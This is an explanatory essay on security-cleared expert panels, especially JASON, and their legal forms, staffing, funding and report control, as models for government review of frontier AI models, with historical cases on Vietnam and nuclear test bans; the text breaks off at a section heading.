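# Cleared scientific panels such as JASON as models for expert review of frontier AI

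## What a cleared scientific panel is

A cleared scientific panel is a group of outside experts with security clearances whom a government asks to judge a matter involving classified information. Members usually keep their jobs in universities or industry and work for the panel a few weeks a year. The United States has relied on such groups since the early Cold War. The best known is JASON, a body of several dozen academic scientists who spend part of each summer on problems that federal agencies bring them. The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon on similar matters until the department merged it into a new board. The National Academies, a private body chartered by Congress that runs expert studies for the government, have also worked with classified material.

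All of these groups share the weakness that outsiders cannot check their secret judgements. Readers who doubt openly published science can look at the data and repeat the calculation, but they often cannot even read a secret judgement. Most of JASON's reports are classified or otherwise restricted, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020). Outsiders therefore have to trust the people the government cleared.

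The same problem arises with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of the information a reviewer would want to see is a state secret. Much more belongs to a company, and quite different rules protect it.

### Classification and access

Secrecy in the United States rests mainly on the president's authority, which the Congressional Research Service (2022) illustrates with executive orders from 1940 onward. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification, based on the harm to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". Only officials with written authority may first classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the expected damage. The information must also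 fall into one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to national security.

Under the order, officials may not classify information to hide an error or spare an agency embarrassment, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. But they may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something new that meets the standard for classification, so a panel's report can be secret even if all its source material is unclassified.

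Under the same order, a person must meet three conditions before seeing classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, a finding commonly known as a security clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement with the government. The person must also have a need to know, which the order defines as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires the specific information for an authorised government task. According to a government briefing pamphlet hosted by The Black Vault, an archive of released documents, whoever holds the information must check that these conditions are met.

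Agencies must establish that an outside expert needs access to classified information before they begin the clearance procedure, so scientists cannot get cleared in advance in case a panel later needs them. Once cleared, they see only what officials decide the task requires, and those officials will often work for the agency whose programme the panel is reviewing.

Some classified information is also protected by a special access programme, often called a compartment, which adds restrictions beyond those that normally apply at the same classification level. Only a handful of senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary access rules will not protect it. The number of people admitted should stay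 "reasonably small". For the most sensitive programmes, an agency head may limit access by the office that oversees the whole classification system to its director alone. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to a compartment, so a panel can easily include some members who have read the key material and others who have not.

Nuclear weapons data fall under a separate system. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs the categories known as Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, and the 2009 White House order expressly leaves them to that statute. A president who wanted to ease access for a new panel could rewrite the general rules by executive order but could not override the Act that way.

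### State secrets and company secrets

Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the US government owns or controls, or that someone produced by or for it. A company's own secrets do not become classified merely because they are dangerous or valuable. This limit is probably the most important part of the order for a reviewer of frontier AI, because most of the evidence belongs to the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a serious outside auditor would need: the model's internals, the training process, the company's allocation of computing power, records of how it makes decisions, and interviews with its staff, none of which would ordinarily be classified.

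Companies protect such material by contract, usually through a nondisclosure agreement. People with clearances also sign a nondisclosure agreement, but theirs is with the government, and breaking it can bring criminal, civil and administrative penalties. A company can release a reviewer from its own agreement whenever it likes. It can also show its files to a foreign citizen or a known critic without a background check, provided that the files contain no government secrets and no other law, such as export control, prohibits it. The company can refuse access to everyone, including people with clearances, and signing its agreement gives a reviewer no right to read the government's papers.

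Government classification is in some ways better regulated than the agreements between AI companies and their reviewers. Under the 2009 order, information loses its classification after ten years by default, with extensions to 25 years and a few longer exceptions. The order also requires agencies to set up procedures that let cleared people challenge a classification without retribution. Company agreements follow no common standard. Brundage and colleagues report that developers grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. A company can therefore have as much control over its reviewers as an agency has over a cleared panel, even when nothing is classified.

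Three kinds of AI evidence may well be classified:

- Threat intelligence, such as what a foreign service is doing to steal a model or to use one. The secret here is often the source as much as the fact.
- Nuclear weapons data. To tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, and so dangerous, an evaluator may need the real figures for comparison.
- Offensive cyber capability, including knowledge of flaws that an agency has found in other people's systems, and tests built on that knowledge.

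The third kind has recently grown. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a framework, voluntary in form, with benchmarks administered by the NSA and a government-managed review window before release. A single model can now involve both kinds of secret.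 Its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, remain the company's property, while the government's test of it may be a state secret that some of the company's engineers cannot read.

How much classified material a reviewer needs depends on the question. A reviewer can mostly do without it when checking whether a company keeps its own safety promises, but may need it to judge whether a model is safe to release. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that any vetting of frontier models must draw on agencies with classified information that could change the answer. He also expects that private auditors would find this information more cumbersome to access than a government agency would. This supports clearing some reviewers, but it does not show that every reviewer needs a clearance or that secret evidence should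 outweigh other evidence.

### Three legal forms

Outsiders cannot inspect a secret judgement, so they have to look at how the panel reached it. The main questions are who picked the members, who set the question, who controls the report, who paid, and whether anyone heeded the advice. An agency that picks the members can pick people who already agree with it, and careful wording of the question can exclude the awkward part of a problem. Control of the report matters even when the panel has been candid, because the agency may be the only reader.

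Under American law, the answers to the first three questions depend on the kind of panel. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), now codified in the U.S. Code as *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), applies to groups that the president or an agency establishes or "utilizes" to obtain advice. Membership should be fairly balanced, and the appointing authority should not improperly influence the members' conclusions. Meetings are open by default, but an agency head may close them for stated reasons, including secrecy. The Act exempts advisory committees of the Central Intelligence Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt that office's committees on national security grounds. Some cleared panels may therefore work without public notice that they exist.

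JASON is the model for a panel run through a contractor. Its steering committee decides who joins, according to SNAC's archival catalogue entry *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, and no official appoints the members. The agencies that commission its studies supply the questions. The current rules under the Act, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), exempt committees that non-federal bodies create and that the executive branch does not actually manage or control. An earlier edition (2017) gave "a contractor or private organization" as an example of such a body. JASON's structure fits this exemption. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, has long handled JASON's administration, and the agencies' money passes through MITRE. In June 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for nuclear warheads, gave MITRE an eight-month,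 $5 million contract that covered three JASON studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019).

Although the panel chooses its members independently, its finished report belongs to the sponsor. The Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified 2016 JASON study on methods for evaluating crop production, and its lawyers invoked a privilege for internal deliberations (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). A study of satellite performance for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, began as an unclassified document for official use but was later classified, after someone requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*. The 2009 order on classification permits classifying a document after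 such a request if the material is not yet officially public, a senior official takes part in the decision, and the document meets the usual standard.

**A board that an official appoints under FACA.** Defense Department officials chose the Defense Science Board's members, assigned its tasks and ran its meetings. The *DSB Charter*, which the department filed in May 2022, allowed up to 40 members. An under secretary asked the board's staff and senior officials, both career and political, for names. A federal officer narrowed the list, the under secretary reviewed it in consultation with the department's White House liaison, and the deputy secretary appointed the members, whose appointments had to be renewed every year. The board worked on specific tasks from the department's leaders and reported back to them through the under secretary. A federal officer called each meeting, prepared the agenda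 and could adjourn the meeting. Members received travel expenses but no pay, and the department estimated the board's operating cost at about $3.7 million a year.

The charter also told members to use their own best judgement and to represent no particular point of view. This structure allows a good board to give unwelcome advice but does not protect it for doing so. Under current regulations, whoever appointed the members can remove them at any time, unless a statute or similar authority provides otherwise. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has since merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board. The successor's charter, the Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), keeps the same pattern. The secretary or deputy secretary approves up to 40 members, with annual renewals, and the department's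 leadership assigns tasks in writing. The estimated cost is about $7.1 million a year. The public can learn little more than that such a board is meeting. A notice in the Federal Register, the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), announced three days of sessions in Huntsville, Alabama, in May, all closed.

**A National Academies committee** works on a task that the agency and the Academies set in a written agreement, normally with agency funding. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, the agency may not use the committee's advice if a federal official managed or controlled the committee. The Academy picks the members and publishes their names. It must also publish the final report, or an abbreviated version if the full text would disclose protected matters such as classified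 information. The Academy therefore has more say over publication than JASON has, but only the government can declassify material.

None of the three forms obliges an agency to act on the advice it receives. Under FACA, committees should be advisory only. If a presidential committee submits a public report, the president must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about its recommendations or why he will do nothing. This requirement does not apply to a secret report to an agency.

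## How JASON is staffed, paid and given its questions

JASON began as summer consulting work for university physicists. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, John Wheeler and other physicists tried to create a full-time organisation for military research, but few colleagues were enthusiastic, according to Physics Today. Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner proposed national security work that professors could do alongside their university posts. Watson recalled in 2014 that there was a lot of money around for defence consulting and said, "We weren't very altruistic" (remarks reprinted in the La Jolla Light, a Californian local newspaper, in 2019).

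According to *JASON past, present, and future*, by the science writer Finkbeiner (2011), about 20 atomic physicists, most of them theorists, formed the group in January 1960 and held their first summer session in Berkeley that year. The Pentagon called the effort Project Sunrise. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of one of the physicists, found that name boring and suggested Jason, after the leader of the Argonauts in Greek myth. Despite the capitals, JASON is not an acronym. Because no agency had created the group, none had a founder's claim to appoint its members.

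### Members

JASON's management, which Finkbeiner calls self-appointed, chooses the group's members. Members may stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to become the group's head in 2011, had been a member for 14 years, which was below the median. He thought it took about that long to learn who the players were and how things worked. Every member held a top-secret clearance.

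Counts of JASON's membership range from 30 to about 70. Lobner (2019) puts it at about 40 by the 1970s, and the Nautilus Institute gives 50 for 2002. Finkbeiner counted 30 to 40 in 2011, Reuters reported about 60 in July 2019, and a Pentagon contract notice of May 2026, copied in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, gives about 70. The 2011 count may be lower only because of who counted as active, since older members can stay on as senior advisers and some people skip a summer. The government's building specification, *JASON facilities requirements* (2021), called for office space for about 40 members in residence, well below the full membership.

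JASON began with physicists and added other fields slowly. In its first decade it worked for a single Pentagon research agency, now called DARPA, mostly on test bans and missile defence, and physicists could handle nearly all of the work. By the early 1970s DARPA had moved into materials and computing, and JASON began to admit non-physicists "after some acrimony", in Finkbeiner's words. JASON also took on problems from other sponsors. The Navy asked about the waves that submarines leave inside the ocean, and the new Department of Energy asked about climate. By the end of the 1980s the members included oceanographers, astronomers, mathematicians and computer scientists. Biologists joined in the 1990s, when the group ran sessions to teach physicists to sequence DNA. In 2011 half the members were still physicists.

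JASON invited its first woman member, Claire Max, in 1983, about 23 years after its founding and after it had brought in people from most of the new disciplines. In 2011 women made up 10 per cent of the group.

A panel on frontier AI would have to adjust faster than JASON did. JASON had decades because its core subject, nuclear weapons, changed little and sponsors kept returning with questions its physicists could answer.

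### From question to report

Any government agency can commission a JASON study by placing an order on the Pentagon's standing contract with MITRE, which administers the group, instead of negotiating a whole new contract. According to an official cited in Aftergood's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019), each order works as a small contract in its own right, and all the work happens under these orders. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010* shows that studies under the standing contract signed in 2021 have covered subjects as different as satellite networks, pulsed power and the ageing of plutonium.

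Sponsors and members settle each study's question together. JASON wants questions that are specific, answerable and useful, and it will not advise on policy. Joyce planned to sort the members' expertise into keywords and ask regular sponsors which ones they needed most. He also planned to tell them that JASON did not think it could do useful social science, which agencies sometimes requested hoping to understand insurgents and terrorists. In 2011 the group had more requests than it could accept. MITRE's duties under the 2026 notice include preparing proposals for sponsors and hosting at least four meetings a year. The main meeting is the summer study, and there are short meetings in Washington in spring and autumn.

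Sponsors told Finkbeiner that they asked JASON only when they really wanted the answer. In a hypothetical case they gave her, the head of an agency correctly suspects that a technology does not work, but the agency's own advisory board politely recommends more research. The head then takes the question to JASON, whose members have no reason to be polite. In a real case, JASON found that nobody could make an electric rail gun small enough for a tank, and the Pentagon stopped the army's programme.

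JASON works in La Jolla, a district of San Diego, in building 29 on the campus of the company General Atomics, where it has met since 1986. The summer study lasts six weeks according to Finkbeiner and six to eight according to the La Jolla Light, while the 2021 specification describes intense use from May through August. Officials from the sponsoring agency come to brief the members, who then analyse the material and write.

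The specification called for at least two rooms for ordinary classified briefings, each seating 40, and a separate suite for compartmented intelligence, with a briefing room for 60 and ten approved computers for writing reports. Nuclear weapons data needed its own area, with locked storage and room for four members to work. JASON also wanted everything in one building, and the government preferred a restaurant within five miles that could accommodate members' irregular hours. Setting up a similar site for another panel would take time and money before the panel could answer any questions.

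Only some members work on any one study. Summaries collected by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) mention "a few members" surveying one subject and a committee interviewing specialists on another. The teams argue from equations and first principles, and occasionally JASON runs an experiment. Members told Finkbeiner that the group's value depended on long arguments in person. These arguments matter more because the work is secret. JASON's members see their main use as judging classified science, which cannot go through ordinary peer review and which small groups of government scientists may pursue for years without being contradicted. JASON's own classified reports cannot go through ordinary peer review either, so much of the criticism has to come from within the group.

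MITRE coordinates the final reports, which go to the sponsors. Some are finished quickly. When two agencies asked how large satellite constellations would affect astronomy, JASON produced a letter report on 10 September 2020 and the longer version in November. A study of census privacy has a 2019 report number but is dated April 2020. Even that is fast compared with the National Academies, whose reports can take years.

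By Finkbeiner's figures, between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified in 2011, while FAS describes about half as unclassified. An unclassified report may still be unavailable to the public, which helps explain why estimates of how much JASON publishes vary.

### Pay and price

Reuters reported in 2019 that JASON did 12 to 15 studies a year at about $500,000 each and that members received about $1,200 a day, up from the $850 that Finkbeiner gives for 2004. At the 2019 rate, six five-day weeks would add about $36,000 to a professor's salary. That is a useful supplement, but a member who loses it still has a job. Finkbeiner estimated that members could earn ten times as much consulting for industry.

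The whole programme cost about $8 million a year in 2019, up from $3.75 million in 2002. The Defense Department provided $1.5 million of the 2002 total, and the Department of Energy and other agencies provided the rest. The price of a study probably understates the cost of keeping the group available. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered up to $7 million of management support for a single year, according to HigherGov. That month it also announced that it needed to raise the ceiling on the standing contract (GovContractFinder, *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program*, 2026).

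Members' time is harder to get. The theorists of 1960 could do nearly all their summer work in La Jolla, but later members had laboratories to run. Spending six weeks away each summer took time from their research and strained their families. Some came for four days a week, only for certain studies, or every other summer. The group called the problem its "sticking coefficient", and in 2011 Finkbeiner considered it JASON's biggest challenge.

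### What the members control and what the sponsor controls

JASON's members are free to give unwelcome answers because they have other employers and usually no single agency provides all their work. In 2011 the group had five to ten sponsors. About 60 per cent of its questions came from the Department of Energy, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies, and the rest came from a changing list of others. Members can decline a study they think is pointless or badly framed. In 2002 they gave up DARPA's funding rather than accept three new members it had chosen.

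Having many sponsors protects JASON less than it seems to, because they all order studies through the same contract. The office that holds the contract can cut off the other sponsors, as the Pentagon's research chief tried to do in 2019.

Sponsors also decide most of what JASON studies, though in 2020 the members chose to study, without pay, how universities could reopen their laboratories during the pandemic. But members cannot investigate a secret programme merely because they suspect something is wrong with it, since the agency controls access to the information.

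JASON also does not control what happens to its finished reports. In August 2018, Steven Aftergood of FAS asked the Department of Agriculture for a copy of the unclassified crop study, *New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production*, under the Freedom of Information Act. Seven months later, USDA (2019) replied that it had found one document of 133 pages and was withholding all of it. The department invoked a privilege that protects advice given before an agency adopts a policy, and argued that a report from outside consultants can count as an internal memorandum if the agency asked for it. It also said that disclosure might inhibit frank discussion and confuse the public about the department's policy.

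The argument fits JASON poorly, because the privilege covers opinions and recommendations on legal or policy matters, and the group's reports are supposed to be technical and to stay out of policy. Whether a method for estimating a harvest works is a technical question, and farmers, traders and other scientists might all have had useful comments on it. The department's letter did not identify the policy decision that the study preceded. Aftergood appealed, and FAS now lists the study among the JASON reports it offers, but does not explain there how or when the text became public.

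According to FAS, in 2019 DARPA rejected an appeal for the release of another unclassified JASON report from 2016, *Counterspace*, on the grounds that it was deliberative and contained information subject to arms export controls.

Sponsors can also decide at the outset that a report will be public. In 2019 the National Science Foundation asked JASON whether other countries were taking advantage of the openness of American academic research, and specified an unclassified report that universities could circulate and discuss. Under the same contract, JASON can therefore produce either a public report or one that nobody outside the agency may read. An agency sponsoring an AI panel would do well to choose between these before the work begins, so that its choice does not depend on whether it likes the findings.

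### Self-selection and the narrow circle

Aftergood, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 2020, argued that because JASON picks its own members, nobody can skew its studies by appointing political allies or unqualified people. He contrasted it with the Defense Business Board, another Pentagon panel, to which the Trump administration had recently made such appointments. Many of the scientific advisers the Pentagon appoints come from the defence industry. Some small academic groups, such as one that advises DARPA on information science, resemble JASON more closely, but their sponsors created them and help choose their members, who usually leave after a few years.

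Because JASON selects its own members, an official who dislikes its conclusions cannot change them by adding allies to the panel. Self-selection does not prevent the official from ending the contract, which is more conspicuous than adding allies, or from not asking JASON for advice, which is less conspicuous.

It also leaves the existing members free to choose people like themselves. Roughly 100 people had belonged to JASON when Finkbeiner published her history of it in 2006, and 43 of them had been elected to the National Academy of Sciences and 11 had won Nobel prizes. Those honors are good evidence of ability, but they also suggest a small and well-connected part of American science, and the late arrival of women is hard to explain by ability alone. Long tenure slows any correction of these imbalances. The radio station WAMC reported in 2019 that few members publicly identify themselves,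 so outsiders can hardly assess the present balance.

JASON broadened its membership beyond physicists, and the pressure to do so seems to have come largely from its sponsors. The physicists needed help with questions about germs and computer networks, and sponsors would have gone elsewhere if JASON had not added other experts. This kind of pressure corrects a shortage of expertise that the sponsor notices, but it does much less to correct an assumption the members share, especially if the sponsor shares it too. The risk from shared assumptions is probably small for a calculation about a rail gun, because others can still disprove a narrow group's wrong answer. Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release involves judgements about acceptable risk, so the answer is more likely to depend on who is on the panel.

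### Conflicts of interest and the advisory committee law

JASON's members have little to gain from the sale of a weapon, but they do have interests as academics, so Finkbeiner goes too far in presenting JASON as advice with "no possible self-interest". For the study of openness in university research, a largely academic panel had to judge the risks of its own way of working. The study of satellites and astronomy concerned working conditions in a field from which JASON had drawn members. There is no sign that either report was biased, and academics were obvious people to ask. The problem would be worse with a panel of AI researchers, because many of them have worked for the companies under review or hope to.

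The published contract terms deal mainly with the manager. In its 2026 notice the Pentagon asked for "independent, objective, and conflict-free" management and planned to limit the competition to university-affiliated research centres and federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit bodies that work for the government under special conflict-of-interest rules. There may be few candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* notes that MITRE was the only bidder for the 2021 contract and that a manager needs a top-secret facility clearance. The restriction on managers does not cover landlords. According to SNAC, JASON uses the campus of General Atomics, a defence and energy contractor.

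FACA, the law on federal advisory committees, probably does not apply to JASON, because the group's structure fits the exemption for outside bodies. The government does not control JASON's charter, and in 2021 it believed that even moving the summer study out of La Jolla required a vote of the members. Agencies do supply the questions, money and classified information, but clients of any consulting firm do much the same. The case for JASON's independence would have been weaker if DARPA had won the right to name members.

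The exemption frees JASON from the Act's rules on balanced membership and open meetings. In its letter, the Department of Agriculture described JASON's members as private individuals under contract, which supports treating the group as an outside body under FACA. But to withhold their report, the department treated it as an internal government memorandum.

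## What governments did with JASON's advice on Vietnam and nuclear weapons

### The bombing of North Vietnam

By early 1966 the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for about a year, and many JASON members doubted that it was achieving anything. With help from George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, they asked Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, whether he would welcome a study, and he said he would. They hoped to help the country find a way out of the stalemate, according to *An Insider's Account*, which Seymour Deitchman wrote from memory nearly 40 years later. Deitchman had worked on the study as a staff member of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit centre that then administered JASON. JASON had more say over its subjects then than it has now, because the Pentagon's research agency paid for each summer's work as a block and the members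 chose topics within it.

The members spent about six weeks in Santa Barbara studying whether the bombing was working and whether a barrier could stop men and supplies from reaching the South. A few also looked at the use of nuclear weapons.

JASON's members concluded that, as of July 1966, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the fighting in the South at its current level. Most of the supplies came from the Soviet Union and China, and foreign aid more than replaced what the bombs destroyed. North Vietnam had so little industry that bombing could directly affect only a small part of its population. Closing the main harbour and destroying the power plants and railways would increase the burden on Hanoi but would not change this assessment. Heavier bombing might in principle limit the fighting in the South, but the members found no basis for saying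 at what level.

The government had already heard most of this. JASON's members were surprised by how much the intelligence agencies already agreed with them, and they described their conclusions as "merely sharpened" versions of what the agencies had written. The CIA had reported in March that air attacks almost certainly could not meaningfully reduce the flow. JASON probably added bluntness and the authority of people who had no part in running the war.

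It is hard to say how much the study changed McNamara's mind. *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff study, quotes the Pentagon's own history of the war, which describes JASON's influence on him as "powerful and perhaps decisive". But the same history also gives weight to the attacks on North Vietnam's petroleum stores that summer. McNamara had agreed to them, and their failure was apparently the deciding factor against further escalation.

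In October 1966 McNamara attached JASON's findings to his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He recommended holding the bombing of the North at 12,000 attack sorties a month, up from about 4,000 at the end of 1965. He proposed only to consider ending the bombing, at a suitable moment in the search for talks. He also wanted to stop the build-up of troops at 470,000, when the Pacific commander had asked for 570,000, and Johnson approved almost exactly McNamara's figure.

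In 1967, a second JASON study was just as critical, finding that the flow of men and materiel had greatly increased since the bombing began. The regular bombing of the North continued until 1968, when the government halted it to encourage negotiations.

John McNaughton, the assistant secretary who heard the 1966 results before McNamara did, was unhappy with them for a different reason. The figures for enemy casualties and infiltration were so uncertain that he could not tell whether he had a winning strategy. According to Deitchman, McNaughton blamed the study for this and did not see it as a reason to rethink the strategy.

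### The barrier

JASON also proposed an alternative to McNamara, a barrier of mines and sensors. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, a volume of the Pentagon's history, reprints the central part of the design. A zone of about 100 by 20 kilometres, along the border between North and South Vietnam and into Laos, would stop people on foot. Another, of about 100 by 40 kilometres, would stop trucks. Aircraft would drop small mines and acoustic sensors that could detect exploding mines or passing vehicles. Patrol aircraft would monitor the sensors day and night and call in strike aircraft with cluster bombs, and other aircraft would then replace the mines. JASON estimated that the system would need 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 sensors a month, and would cost about $800 million a year, mostly for munitions.

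From the beginning, the barrier was a system for directing bombs. Its designers hoped it would ease the pressure to bomb the North, and in principle it could have, because it needed only about 500 strike sorties a month, roughly 4 per cent of the number then flown against North Vietnam. But McNamara proposed to build the barrier and continue bombing the North.

The members said they expected the North Vietnamese to learn to cope with the first version of the barrier, perhaps quickly, by sweeping mines, fooling the sensors and luring aircraft into ambushes. If the barrier worked, North Vietnam could send its supplies by sea or through Cambodia. The Americans would also have trouble telling whether it worked, because their estimates of infiltration were unreliable. Deitchman recalls that the group gave McNamara odds of about one in twenty that it would work.

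McNamara went ahead anyway. He met the group on 30 August and again, in Massachusetts, on 6 September. On 13 September the Pacific commander, Admiral Sharp, called the barrier "impracticable", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that it would take money from their existing programmes. Two days later McNamara appointed a general to manage the project. In his October memorandum he estimated that the barrier would cost about $1 billion and require 10,000 to 20,000 troops. He conceded to Johnson that it might not be fully effective at first but said he believed it could become so, and did not mention any long odds.

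Deitchman also writes that American forces later placed the sensors around the Marine base at Khe Sanh, during the siege of 1968. The artillery officer there had visited the Santa Barbara study and knew how to use the sensors to find North Vietnamese troops and direct fire at them. Deitchman thinks this helped greatly to end the siege. If he is right, the sensors were good at finding targets around a fixed position, which is a much easier task than closing a supply route through the mountains.

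### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In the spring of 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official say it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to ...". The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that Dyson and three colleagues were so appalled they decided to study the matter. Deitchman had heard similar talk from officers who wanted to close the mountain passes into Laos.

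*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, set out to evaluate the military consequences of using such weapons. The report is dated March 1967, but Steven Weinberg, one of its authors, later concluded in a recollection for the Nautilus Institute that they must have done the work in the summer of 1966. The report also considered how the other side could retaliate. According to the Nautilus Institute's publication of the same title, this included how the Soviet Union or China might get nuclear weapons to guerrillas and how vulnerable American bases would be. An appendix dealt with the helicopter park at An Khe and the harbour at Da Nang.

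*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* found that using nuclear weapons would bring "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost" (Kucia, *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*). JASON now declines to advise on policy, but the four scientists who wrote this study also judged the politics. Although they did not claim to offer a complete political analysis, they thought the effects of using the weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic" (Nautilus Institute, *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*).

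Deitchman returned to the Pentagon that autumn, heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and infers that the study had the desired effect. The evidence for this is weak, because he could not remember anyone discussing the subject with McNamara, and Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research chief until about that time, did not recall a briefing. The idea also came back in February 1968. Peter Hayes, who interviewed Deitchman, pointed to memoranda from that month in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for planners to examine nuclear options at Khe Sanh.

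### Exposure and protest

In June 1971 newspapers revealed the Pentagon's secret history, soon known as the Pentagon Papers, from which readers could learn about the barrier and who had proposed it. In April 1972 an anti-war group of New York academics and students occupied the physics building at Columbia University, according to Weinrub's *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation*. That summer, angry colleagues in Europe contested the presence of JASON physicists who had come to lecture (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023). *Science Against the People*, a 1972 booklet by the Berkeley physicist Schwartz and fellow activists, accused JASON of developing "automated warfare".

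JASON members argued that advisers inside a government can restrain it. An official who ignores protesters may still listen to physicists who have read the secret files and can show him that his plan will fail. Critics answered that such advisers mainly help the government do what it already wants. Science for the People, a magazine of radical scientists, published the argument that close ties between elite academics and agencies help officials carry out policies of "sweeping social consequences" without the public's knowledge or consent.

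The work on the bombing partly supports the members, because McNamara used their findings to argue against escalation and might have had a harder time without them. The barrier supports the critics. The Pentagon's historian called its designers a "distinguished array of American technologists", and McNamara gained the benefit of that reputation along with the design. The members could not make him cut the bombing in exchange, or withdraw the design when he did not. A panel that only judges an existing programme runs less of this risk than one that also invents a replacement.

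Secrecy also distorted the argument. The protesters knew about the mines and sensors, but the nuclear study was still classified, and it was the clearest case of members trying to prevent something terrible. The Pentagon took 19 years to answer the Nautilus Institute's request for the study, and the public couldn't read it until 2003.

### What small nuclear tests would add

In the 1990s, JASON took up much narrower questions about nuclear weapons. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and President Clinton wanted a treaty banning all tests. Some officials and members of Congress argued that the country still needed small explosions to be sure its weapons worked, and several nuclear powers interpreted a "comprehensive" ban as allowing them. The Department of Energy asked JASON how useful tests of various sizes would be.

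A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the primary, conventional explosives crush a plutonium core, and a small amount of "boost gas" then undergoes fusion and increases the yield. The primary sets off the secondary, which provides most of the energy. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) considered how much of this sequence a test of each size could check.

| Nuclear yield, in TNT equivalent | What a test could contribute |
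|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds ("hydronuclear") | Very little. Engineers would have to alter the primary drastically, and nobody had made a persuasive case that such tests could detect small changes in performance. |
| Up to 100 tons | A partial and possibly misleading view of the stage before boosting. |
| Up to about 500 tons | A check that the boost gas ignites and begins to burn, useful for the long term only if testing never stops. |
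| Above about 10,000 tons | Possible proof that a repair to a serious fault has worked. |

The main question was whether to allow tests of up to 500 tons. A few years of such tests would improve the theory, but the weapons in doubt would be those that the laboratories rebuilt later, perhaps by different methods. To check them, the government would have to keep testing indefinitely, which would turn the ban into a treaty that only limited the size of tests. The panel thought the money would be better spent on inspecting the weapons closely, replacing ageing parts and taking simple steps to widen performance margins, such as adjusting the boost gas.

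JASON based its confidence in the existing weapons on more than 1,000 past tests, about 150 of them on modern types. It concluded that the United States could safely accept a permanent test ban, as long as the country could withdraw if a grave and unexpected fault appeared. JASON also assumed that the United States would develop no new weapon designs, so a government that planned to develop them could not simply rely on the conclusion.

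*The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (Garwin 1995) describes how the JASON study reached officials. Richard Garwin wrote the study with others, including four veterans of the nuclear weapons laboratories whom the chairman, Sidney Drell, had recruited as full-time members. The group agreed on its summary by mid-July, and Drell briefed senior officials and the heads of the laboratories. On 4 August a senator read out an excerpt to support spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests, though Garwin thought he had taken it out of context. The Department of Energy then gave the whole summary to another senator, which made it public.

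A week later Clinton announced that he would seek "a true zero yield" ban. The study very probably helped, since it addressed the point in dispute and his officials had just heard its results. But Clinton already wanted a test ban, and Garwin himself credits the wider technical debate within the government.

Opponents of a ban also cited the summary. In the Congressional Record (1995), a senator called it "a political report, not a technical report", with conclusions that were "generally preordained", but still quoted it in support of the experiments he favoured. The passage he read endorsed experiments in which the nuclear material never reaches criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, but described tests too small to start boosting as "of limited value". The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* instead cited the summary's statement that monitoring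 a limit on very small tests would require cooperative on-site inspections.

### How long plutonium lasts

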